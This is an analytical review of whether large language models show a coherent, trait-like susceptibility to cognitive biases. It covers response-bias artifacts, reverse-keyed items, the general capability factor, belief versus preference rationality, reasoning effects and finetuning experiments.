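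For sunk cost, Xiao and Yu gave each model a record of ten search steps that had led nowhere, or an equally long record of neutral steps. The score is how much less often the model switched to a productive line of search after the failed steps than after the neutral ones. Qwen3-Next switched 63.5 percentage points less often, while MiniMax M2.5, the model most susceptible to anchoring, showed no effect. Presenting the work as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference, so the earlier searches may have influenced the later ones without any reluctance to waste one's own effort.

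Across the nine models, sunk cost and the main version of anchoring have a rank correlation of −0.52, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.9 to 0.2. With either of the earlier anchoring versions, the correlation is close to zero. Confirmation bias, measured as the accuracy a model lost when the user suggested a wrong answer, correlates with anchoring at 0.61 in the main version, 0.11 in the first and −0.15 in the second. A modest change to the search tool therefore removes the apparent relationship between confirmation bias and anchoring seen in the main version.

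### Whether people are any more consistent

Someone who thinks bias susceptibility is a trait can reply that human biases also depend on context, and that we don't conclude from this that people have no stable characteristics. People neglect base rates less when a problem gives natural frequencies, such as 10 patients in 1,000, instead of probabilities. Their resistance to sunk costs also varied widely between Aczel and colleagues' three versions of the task.

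The reply answers those who reject a trait merely because average scores change. But it doesn't help when rankings change, because that weakens the case for a trait in people too. For instance, different people seemed to be susceptible on each of the three sunk cost tasks. If models are no more consistent than that, their susceptibility lacks coherence, as people's seems to.

Context doesn't always affect models the way it affects people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi included reworded versions of three classic problems, which people find easier than the originals. Rewording made only one of the problems easier for the models, a problem about interpreting an AIDS test, and it didn't help the Llama 2 models. The researchers suggest that the classic versions were easier because the models had been trained on them. A model's score on a famous problem may partly reflect how familiar the problem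 is.

### Data that would settle the question

To find out whether models' ranking by bias susceptibility is stable, researchers would need to test the same models on several biases, each in several wordings and at least two settings, with repeated runs and a fixed amount of reasoning. They would also need to publish every model's score in every condition, because averages across models hide changes in ranking.

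Three kinds of correlation matter for judging whether models have a common susceptibility to bias. The first is between scores for the same bias in different settings, such as anchoring in a direct question and in a search task. If this were near zero, there would be no general susceptibility to anchoring for other biases to correlate with. The second is between different biases in the same setting, and the third is between different biases in different settings. Suppose that anchoring and framing correlate at 0.5 when both are tested with direct questions, but at 0.05 when one is tested with a direct question and the other with a search task. The 0.5 would then probably reflect how models handle direct questions. If the correlation stayed near 0.4 across settings, a common susceptibility would be much more plausible.

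Part of this work needs no new experiments. *The Bias is in the Details* scored every model on every bias at all five levels of detail, so its scores can be used to check whether models keep the same ranking as prompts get longer. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* has scores for each bias with and without an earlier message. Neither dataset includes agent tasks, and Xiao and Yu's ten models are too few to estimate a correlation well. A study of 40 or more models from different families, with both direct questions and agent tasks, would be the most useful next step.

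## How response habits can look like a trait

Bias scores from direct questions may correlate because the questions share an answer format. Suppose a benchmark tests every bias with yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is always the biased answer. A model that tends to answer "yes" will appear prone to every bias tested, including the sunk cost fallacy and framing effects. This tendency is a response bias, a habit of favouring one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the question's content.

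Even a moderate response bias can produce a lot of apparent coherence. If susceptibility to each bias and the preference for "yes" each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models, scores for two unrelated biases will correlate at 10²/(10² + 10²) = 0.5.

Survey researchers have long had the same problem with people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 percent for the human tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. The usual remedy is to reverse some of the questions. In a sunk cost test, half the items could ask whether to continue a failing project and half whether to abandon it. A model prone to the sunk cost fallacy would answer "yes" to continuing and "no" to abandoning, while a model that habitually answers "yes" would say it to both. The questions about abandoning are called reverse-keyed items because the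 trait pushes their answers in the opposite direction.

### The forward and reverse test

Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff used reverse-keyed items to find out whether differences between models come from traits or from response bias. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, released in June 2026, they describe an answer as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

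Here xᵢⱼ is respondent i's answer to item j, m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait, bᵢ is their response bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The key kⱼ is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. It multiplies only the trait, so reversing an item flips the sign of the trait's effect and leaves the response bias unchanged.

A neuroticism questionnaire might include two items rated from 1 to 5, "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool". Ignoring noise, someone with a trait level of 4 and no response bias answers 4 and 2. Someone with an average trait level of 3 who habitually answers one point too high answers 4 and 4. If the questionnaire had only forward-keyed items, both people would get the same score.

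Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves

forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

A higher b raises both means, while a higher θ raises one and lowers the other. Across respondents, the covariance of the two means is therefore Var(b) − Var(θ). It is negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positive when they differ mainly in response bias. If θ and b are unrelated, each mean has a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b), so the correlation between them is

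r = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ))

Solving for response bias's share of the systematic variation between respondents gives (1 + r)/2. For neuroticism, r was +0.68 across language models and −0.82 across people, so response bias accounted for 84 percent of that variation among models and 9 percent among people.

Any remaining noise pulls r toward zero and both shares toward 50 percent, so the gap between models and people would look smaller than it is. If θ and b were correlated, the sign of r would still show which of the two varied more, but the formula would overstate the larger share.

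### Results from 56 models

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open models and 10 proprietary ones, treating each as one respondent. The models took a 300-item personality inventory, which 20,993 people had also taken, and 24 risk questionnaires and tasks from a study of 1,507 people. The researchers counted each of the five personality traits as a separate instrument, for a total of 29. The models answered each item in a new conversation, with randomness set to zero.

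The table gives the correlation between forward and reverse means for each personality trait. The last column leaves out five models that gave the same number for every item.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
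| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Without the five uniform responders, the range for models would be about 78 to 87 percent.

Response bias also made the instruments look reliable. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the correlation between items was close to zero. Across all 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and apparent consistency was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

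Balance has this effect because researchers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items before adding them up. A habit of answering high therefore raises a model's score on forward items and lowers it on reversed ones. This makes forward items correlate positively with each other and negatively with reversed items. With equal numbers of forward and reversed items, these correlations nearly cancel, so only the trait can keep the average correlation well above zero. The average was well above zero in people but not in models.

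Some models answered too high and others too low, which counts against the idea that training models to please users has made them all agreeable. Each model's response bias was fairly stable, but more so within one type of instrument than between questionnaires and tasks. Biases that share an answer format could therefore form a separate factor in a battery of bias tests.

A positive correlation between mean responses to forward and reversed items could arise because models prefer high numbers or because they overlook the reversal. Neither explanation involves the trait the instrument is meant to measure. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which used models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found a pattern that fits misreading of reversed and negated items better than a general tendency to agree. Misread negation explains little of Meyer and colleagues' result, though, since leaving out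 reversed items that contain a negation barely changed their correlations.

### More capable models

More capable models show less response bias, but they still show some. The open models in Meyer and colleagues' study ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones had only slightly less response bias, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25 that were not statistically significant. The proprietary models had less bias, matching the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but they had about twice the median person's response bias on openness and extraversion.

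Preferences for particular answer positions also shrink in stronger models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option through positions A to D on an exam-style benchmark. When the prompt included five solved examples, accuracy varied by 56.9 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 2.2 for GPT-5.2. However, when GPT-5.2 was prompted to think step by step, its accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Position barely affected DeepSeek-V3.2 when it reasoned at length before answering.

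These questions had right answers, which a capable model can find wherever they appear among the options. Many bias tests instead offer options close in value, such as saving 200 people for certain or a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Response habits have more influence on such choices. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), Ok, Park and Lee found that reordering the options changed a model's answer mostly when its two most likely answers had similar probabilities.

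### Response bias in paired bias tests

Meyer and colleagues did not test a battery of judgment biases such as anchoring, framing and sunk cost, so their figure of 81 to 90 percent doesn't carry over to bias scores. Some of their items, such as "I like to go to parties", may also apply so poorly to a language model that there is no trait worth measuring. Unlike personality questionnaires, most bias tests measure the difference between a control answer and a treatment answer, so if a model answers one point too high both times, the extra point cancels out.

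Malberg and colleagues divide their score by the larger answer, which can reintroduce the effect of a response habit. A drop from 5 to 3 counts as 0.40 but a drop from 7 to 5 as only 0.29, so a model that habitually answers high will look less biased on every test with this scale and scoring.

A rough calculation shows how much correlation this could create. Suppose the real shifts on two biases are unrelated and vary between models by 25 percent of their average size. Suppose also the larger answer varies by 15 percent, because some models answer higher than others on both tests. The two scores will then correlate at about 0.15²/(0.15² + 0.25²) = 0.26, which is twice the average that Stango and Zinman found between biases in people. Dividing by the length of the scale instead of by the larger answer, as Kraishan does, avoids the problem.

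No choice of divisor removes a habit of using only part of the scale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as if they were particular employees. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers was 1.19 for the real employees and 0.79 for the models. If the models compressed their answers by that ratio, a three-point shift would shrink to two points. Subtracting one answer from another would cancel a constant added to both, but it can't correct compression, which shrinks the difference itself. Models that compress their answers more would score closer to zero on every bias, in either direction.

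Response habits might contribute to the small positive average correlation in Malberg and colleagues' data, but that average was only 0.03 to 0.05, so they can't have produced much coherence. They are a bigger problem for scores that have no control prompt. In the 45-model study of prompt detail, for example, an irrelevant answer counted as resisting the bias, so a habit of going off topic would raise a model's resistance scores for all eight biases. That may help explain why those scores correlated at about 0.5.

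Researchers could check for such effects if studies published the control answers along with the scores. A model's control answers show how high it usually answers and how much of the scale it uses. If two biases still correlated after adjusting for these two habits, the habits would be a much less likely explanation.

### What balancing the options fixes

Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in half of their tests, which largely cancels the effect of a preference for a position in the list. Suppose a model would answer 5 and 3 without such a preference, but favors later options enough to move each answer by one point. It then answers 6 and 4 with the usual order, and 4 and 2 with the reversed order. The scores are 0.33 and 0.50, which average 0.42, close to the 0.40 it would score without the preference. Reversing the order does not correct for a preference for high ratings,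 because "7" is the same rating wherever it appears in the list.

Balancing can also make a model that ignores the content look neutral. If the biased option is A in half the items and B in the other half, a model that always picks A scores 50 percent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) points out that a model with no preference between the options gets the same score.

Models that only sometimes pick by letter are more of a problem for correlations. Suppose a model would choose the biased option 80 percent of the time based on content alone, but picks by letter in 40 percent of cases. Its balanced score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 percent. If most models score above 50 percent on two biases, those that pick by letter more often will score lower on both, and the biases will correlate positively. If most models score above 50 percent on one bias and below it on the other, the same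 habit will produce a negative correlation.

To detect this, researchers can report how often a model changes its choice when the options are reordered. Ok and colleagues call this the flip rate, and measured it for 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks by rotating the options through every position. A model that always answers A picks a different option after each rotation, so all its answers count as flips. Combining a model's answer probabilities from each order and its reverse removed about a third of the flips, but some of that reduction came from models settling on the same wrong option.

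Yes-or-no questions are also hard to interpret, because a model may choose "yes" for the word itself or its position on the page rather than as a verdict. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reported that most of the models it tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so their decision depended on how the question was phrased. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were also sensitive to label changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

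*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the effect of an answer's position from the effect of the word itself in ten recent models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The questions asked whether the model approved or opposed an action, listed "yes" first or last, and sometimes replaced the words with neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91 toward "no". Balancing the answer order would remove the −0.21 that came from position but leave the −0.70 that came from the word.

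GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias on the usual measure (−0.08). But it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when the labels were neutral and every surface feature was balanced. Reasoning reduced the figure to 0.22. Huang concludes that balance is "necessary but not sufficient".

Huang also found that response habits had the most effect on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. Gemini 3 Flash looked nearly unbiased largely because it had firm views on all but three dilemmas. Likewise, a model could get a low framing score just because it strongly preferred one option, whatever the frame.

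One solution is to drop the answer format. Huang had the models state their decisions in their own words, and a separate model recorded each decision. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers, and the recorded decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the tested models' graded ratings of the same dilemmas. Running a bias battery both with and without the answer format would show how much of any correlation between biases depends on the format.

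### Differences that response bias does not explain

Some stable differences between models remain after accounting for response bias. In April 2026, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, analysed 74.9 million ratings of single words by ten open models. The models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 dimensions, such as how concrete a word is or how strongly people associate it with men or women, and gave each rating five times. For each dimension, Kriegmair and Wulff split a rating into five parts:

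yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

The overall average is μ, and τᵢ is the part of word i's rating that the models share. βⱼ is model j's tendency to rate everything high or low, and εᵢⱼₖ is noise in repetition k. The remaining term, ιᵢⱼ, is how far model j's rating of word i differs, apart from noise, from what its general tendency and the shared rating would predict. If models differed only in a constant response bias and noise, ιᵢⱼ would be zero.

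Instead, it accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 percent for how positive a word is to 34.0 percent for its association with gender. In simulated data without such differences, the figure was always below 0.033 percent.

Some of the 16.9 percent could still come from a response habit. A model that squeezes the scale rates extreme words less extremely than other models do, and the equation includes this difference in the model's individual views. But squeezing alone wouldn't explain why a model's deviations on 13 of the dimensions predicted its deviations on the remaining one 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' deviations did. If every model only squeezed or stretched a shared set of views, all the models' deviations would follow the same pattern, so other models' deviations would predict about as well as the model's own.

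The study established that models have repeatable, individual reactions to particular words, but these are not evidence of a general trait. A general tendency to find words exciting would appear in βⱼ, as would a habit of favouring one end of the scale, and the two can't be separated because the study measured excitement in only one direction. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the reactions persist when the words appear in context and whether they predict how a model behaves in other tasks. If models react just as individually to particular bias problems, each could have a stable profile of biases even if susceptibility to anchoring, framing and sunk cost is not correlated across models.

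## Whether rationality in models is separate from general ability

If models that resist anchoring also tend to resist framing and sunk costs, the cause could be general ability, even if response habits have been ruled out. A model that follows instructions and calculates well will probably do better on many kinds of test, including some tests of bias. A rationality score would then rank models much as an ordinary ability benchmark does. In people, rationality tests correlate substantially with intelligence but seem to measure something else as well. This may not be true of language models, because their scores on different ability tests correlate more strongly with one another than people's do.

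### The general capability factor

A single factor, called the general capability factor, accounts for most differences between models on ordinary ability benchmarks. The best-known early evidence comes from Ilić and Gignac (2024), who analysed 591 models on 12 tests of arithmetic, history, commonsense reasoning and other subjects. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

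Some of that gap comes from more reliable tests, since a model can answer thousands of questions. But the six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63 on average. The 66 percent figure also overstates how unified the models' abilities were, because a one-factor solution fitted the data poorly and Ilić and Gignac had to add a second factor for knowledge and reading.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even stronger factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. It accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. If the benchmarks had only this factor in common, any two of them would correlate at about 0.58 or higher.

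Krakauer analysed models from short periods separately to see whether the factor had changed over time. On five benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 percent among seven from the following six months. Among four models released after that, including the first reasoning models, it explained 64 percent on four benchmarks. Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that developers had begun to specialise. However, four unrelated benchmarks scored on four models would typically produce a first component of around 60 percent by chance. The fall from 92 to 77 percent is more credible, but seven models per period is very few.

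### How shared progress and training produce a factor

Ability scores can correlate this strongly without a single underlying ability. Krakauer points out that models, unlike people in a psychology study, are not a sample from a natural population. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train on overlapping text, and work to raise scores on benchmarks they know about.

Progress over time is enough to produce a strong factor. Suppose release date explains 60 percent of the variance in each of five benchmarks, which is within the range Krakauer found, and the benchmarks have nothing else in common. Any two will correlate at 0.60, and the first component will explain (1 + 4 × 0.60)/5 = 68 percent of the variance. The factor in Krakauer's data reflects more than progress over time, because 77 percent remained after removing the time trend.

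The scale of training can have the same effect among models released at the same time. A larger model trained on more text will usually know more law, medicine and history, even though these subjects involve different facts. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the three composites of knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with general ability, which rose most steeply below about 10 billion parameters. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects something like intelligence or only "achievement", meaning acquired knowledge and skill.

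Bias scores could correlate in the same way. Better arithmetic might reduce base rate neglect, while more psychology textbooks in the training data might teach a model the answer to the Linda problem. If newer and larger models had both advantages, both biases would decrease together even if no common resistance to bias caused it.

Existing benchmarks disagree about whether bias falls as capability rises. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's overall bias and its size or user rating. But in *The Bias is in the Details*, the correlations between biases fell from about 0.5 across all 45 models to about 0.2 among the closed and larger ones. We would expect this drop if differences in capability produced much of the correlation, because the larger models presumably differ less in capability.

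### Better beliefs, more human-like preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of stronger and weaker models. It tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 on 16 questions from psychology experiments. The models were a large advanced model, a smaller model of the same generation, and an older model from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and six concerned preferences about risk and time. Each model answered every question 100 times.

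Bini and colleagues classed an answer as rational if it followed Bayes' rule or expected utility theory, in which the value of each outcome is weighted by its probability. They classed it as human-like if it departed from those rules in the way people usually do, and as "other" if it did neither. The table gives the estimated change in the share of each kind of answer, in percentage points, after controlling for model family.

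| Kind of answer | From older to advanced models | From smaller to larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, belief questions | +41 | +24 |
| Human-like, belief questions | −33 | −16 |
| Rational, preference questions | −23 | −33 |
| Human-like, preference questions | +27 | +22 (not significant) |

Larger and more advanced models answered belief questions more rationally but preference questions less rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro shows the contrast most clearly, with rational answers to all ten belief questions and human-like answers to five of the six preference questions.

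This split is evidence against a single rationality factor. If one trait explained answers to both kinds of question, the changes that make a model more advanced should have moved both in the same direction. If capability instead correlated at 0.6 with rational beliefs and −0.5 with rational preferences, and nothing else connected the two, they would correlate with each other at 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30, which would rule out a positive manifold. The split is also evidence against equating rationality with capability, at least under this scoring.

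The split may not hold for other models, because the statistical tests allow for chance in the choice of questions but not in the choice of models, and the study included only four models of each type. Most of the questions are also famous, so advanced models may have learned the answers to the belief questions. All four large models avoided conjunction errors and the gambler's fallacy in every run. On anchoring, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were always rational, Claude 3 Opus was rational 43 percent of the time, and Llama 3 70B never was.

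Larger models are not always more capable. GPT-4o counts as the smaller version of GPT-4 in this study, yet it scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (88.7 against 86.5). Gemini 1.5 Pro and its smaller version, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had nearly equal MMLU scores (81.9 and 81.0), but Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions and Flash to only five. This suggests that rational beliefs depend on more than what MMLU measures, although a single benchmark is a crude measure of capability.

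Bini and colleagues also used two tasks that models are less likely to have memorised. In one, six models saw a chart of a random series and forecast its next values. Each value was a fixed fraction of the one before, plus a random shock. People overestimate this fraction, so they expect a high value to be followed by another high one. The larger models' one-step-ahead forecasts implied a fraction close to the true one, while the smaller models overestimated it as people do. But the larger models also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead, or when the prompt described how the series worked.

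In the other task, the models chose how much to invest after seeing a stock's price chart. People invest more when the most eye-catching days on the chart had high returns. Bini and colleagues report that this effect was stronger in larger models, and treat this as further evidence of human-like preferences. However, the smaller models mostly invested slightly less when those days had high returns. Adding the published coefficients gives an effect close to zero for GPT-4, slightly negative for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and positive only for Claude 3 Opus. So two of the three larger models were closer to ignoring the eye-catching days than to investing as people do.

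One intervention moved beliefs and preferences in the same direction. When a prompt told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the increase on belief questions was only marginally significant. A common factor could produce this pattern, but the effects are small, and more detailed instructions did not increase them. Summarizing known human biases and telling the models to avoid them reduced rational answers to three questions about risk by 29 points compared with the simple prompt.

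### Whether human-like preferences are errors

The split between beliefs and preferences is a split in rationality only if human-like preferences are irrational. The table shows the percentage of human-like answers the four large models gave to each preference question.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
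| Loss aversion | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Probability weighting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow framing | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

Some of these preferences, such as loss aversion, are easy to defend. Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, conflicts with expected utility theory, but a cautious investor might reasonably want odds they can check. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting a low offer is irrational for someone who cares only about money but can be rational for someone who also cares about fairness.

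Diminishing sensitivity is harder to defend. In one version of the question, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both versions, the certain option leaves the person $1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them $1,000 or $2,000 richer. Most people take the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second. Three of the four models did the same in every run. A taste for safety can't explain the switch, because the outcomes are the same in both versions.

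Even this question is not fully decisive, because the certain option and the gamble have the same expected value. A model that maximizes average winnings should therefore be indifferent between them, and could choose differently in each version without violating expected utility theory. If its choice follows the wording in all 100 runs, though, the wording still affected the choice. Bini and colleagues also class gambling in both versions as "other", even though that pattern is consistent for someone who enjoys risk.

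These answers also may not express preferences at all. In one example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30 or say that it was indifferent. Its written reasoning went back and forth over whether to answer "Indifferent", on the grounds that an AI has no personal preferences and cannot receive money.

The objection therefore weakens the case against a single factor but does not defeat it. Someone who fully accepts the objection could drop the preference questions and look for a factor in beliefs alone. But that factor would cover far less than people usually mean by rationality. It would consist largely of probability and statistics, the parts of rationality most likely to overlap with general ability.

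### What reasoning changes

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and some let users turn this off. Researchers can therefore change how well a model performs on subjects such as mathematics without altering its weights. If bias resistance were simply capability, turning reasoning on should improve it too.

Tak and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning on four axioms of choice, which together imply that an agent maximises expected utility:

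- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. The researchers asked each question twice with the options swapped, and a change of choice counted as a violation.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: as the chance of winning $30 instead of $10 rises from 0 to 100 percent, the agent switches from a certain $20 to the gamble only once.
- Independence: adding the same third possibility to two gambles does not change which one the agent prefers.

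Models across several families and sizes complied with the four axioms more often when they reasoned. These axioms largely avoid the objection about preferences, because a cautious agent and a reckless one can both satisfy all four. However, the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model can therefore answer those questions by arithmetic, so better compliance with these two axioms may reflect only better calculation.

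Reasoning also did not make every choice conform to expected utility. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely, showed little loss aversion and treated probabilities almost exactly as stated. But it was strongly averse to unknown odds, and it priced objects lower when selling than when buying, the reverse of the human endowment effect.

The weak loss aversion seems to conflict with Bini and colleagues' finding that preferences become more human-like as models advance. One likely reason is that they tested models that predate reasoning models. They also asked for the choice before the explanation, so the models had little opportunity to calculate before choosing. GPT-5.6's nearly risk-neutral choices suggest that the trend may not extend to current models. Ambiguity aversion is the exception, since it was very strong in both studies.

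Calculation helps less with judgments that have no right answer. Kraishan tested such judgments by giving four reasoning models management scenarios, with five items for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability bias and confirmation bias. The experiment requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of one). None of the biases reliably rose or fell as the models reasoned more. Reasoning models were also no less biased than matched models without reasoning. Their average bias score, ignoring direction, was 0.03 higher, with a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 0.07.

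The amount of reasoning varied less than these limits did. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model to follow them, and it averaged only 620 tokens at the highest limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model used. With only five items per bias, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

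Loss aversion is also a special case, because its average score was −0.59, the furthest from zero of the six biases. Kraishan notes that a model maximising expected value would produce this reversal. The largest apparent bias in the experiment may therefore consist of reasonable answers, in which case we would not expect more reasoning to reduce it.

The two experiments suggest that extra reasoning improves rationality mainly when there is something to calculate, as there often is in the axiom tests. An anchoring question about how much of a budget to spend on advertising involves no calculation, and the anchor had about the same influence however long the models reasoned. Resistance to some biases may therefore depend on capability while resistance to anchoring mostly does not. A single factor would then be unlikely to explain both.

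### Testing for a factor beyond capability

A direct test would ask whether bias scores still correlate among equally capable models. For two biases, the correlation that remains after controlling for capability is

(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between resistance to the two biases, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with capability. Suppose resistance to anchoring and resistance to framing each correlate at 0.6 with capability. If they correlate at 0.40 with each other, the correction reduces that to 0.06, so capability explains nearly all of their relationship. If they correlate at 0.60 with each other, the corrected correlation is 0.38, which would be good evidence that they share something besides capability.

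This calculation requires an accurate measure of capability. If the two biases share only capability, they will correlate at 0.36, and controlling for a perfect measure of capability would reduce this to zero. Controlling for a measure that correlates at 0.9 with true capability would leave a correlation of about 0.10, not far below the average of 0.13 that Stango and Zinman found between biases in people. A single benchmark such as MMLU is therefore not enough. Researchers should combine several benchmarks that contain no bias questions. They should also check whether the relationship between capability and bias is curved, because a linear correction would not fully remove the effect of capability if it is.

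A study could remove the effects of capability and release date together from bias scores, much as Krakauer removed the time trend from ability scores. If the adjusted scores still had a common component larger than expected by chance, that component would be a candidate for a general rationality factor.

Controlling for capability could also remove some of the variation in scores that comes from rationality, because resisting a tempting wrong answer helps on ordinary benchmarks too. But those benchmarks already measure that part of rationality. Someone deciding whether to run a separate bias test mainly needs to know whether it predicts anything that capability scores do not.

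Haznitrama and colleagues provide a small example of such a prediction, though not for bias. They gave ten models a battery of adapted neuropsychological tests. The total score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks, so it mostly duplicated that average. One test, an image version of Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09 with the average but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. The ARC-AGI 2 correlation is based on only six models, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 0.99. The other two tests in the battery had weaker, non-significant correlations with the benchmarks chosen to match them.

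A bias factor might be tested by whether it predicts how consistent a model's purchasing advice is when a supplier's wording changes. Suppose that consistency correlates at 0.5 with capability and 0.4 with the bias factor, so that the bias factor alone explains 16 percent of the variance in consistency. If the bias factor correlates at 0.6 with capability, adding it to capability as a predictor raises the variance explained only from 25 to 26.6 percent, and researchers would need roughly 370 independent models to detect the improvement reliably. If the bias factor correlates at only 0.2 with capability, the variance explained rises to 34 percent, and about 60 models would be enough.

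## What in training or inside a model could link its biases

Susceptibility is a trait only if something makes several biases rise or fall together in the same model. The cause could be the text the model learned from, later training on feedback, a mechanism inside the network, or the role that a prompt assigns. Researchers can't identify which it is from correlations between bias scores, but they sometimes can by changing one of these factors in an experiment.

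Such an experiment may reveal a stable profile or a general factor. A model has a stable profile if it keeps its own pattern of high and low biases from one test to the next. A general factor also requires that models high on one bias tend to be high on the others. The invented scores below show a stable profile without a general factor.

| Model | Anchoring | Framing | Sunk cost | Base rate neglect | Average |
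|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, first test | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| T, second test | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| U, first test | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| U, second test | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Models T and U are easy to tell apart by their bias profiles, which barely change between tests. But each model is more biased than the other on two of the four biases, and both would get the same score on a single measure of rationality.

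### Exchanging the finetuning data

Developers usually build a chatbot in two main stages. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and finetuning trains it further on a smaller set of instructions and good answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky tested which stage does more to shape a model's biases. They started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had finetuned them on different instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They then finetuned each model on each set three times, using different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and some of the starting values. This produced 12 models, which they scored on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark.

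Models' bias profiles varied more with the pretrained model than with the instruction data. The average distance between two models' profiles was 11 percent smaller if they shared a pretrained model than if they didn't, and 4 percent smaller if they shared instruction data. The same pattern appeared in six models that other groups had finetuned from Llama 2 and Mistral, where the differences were 10 and 1 percent.

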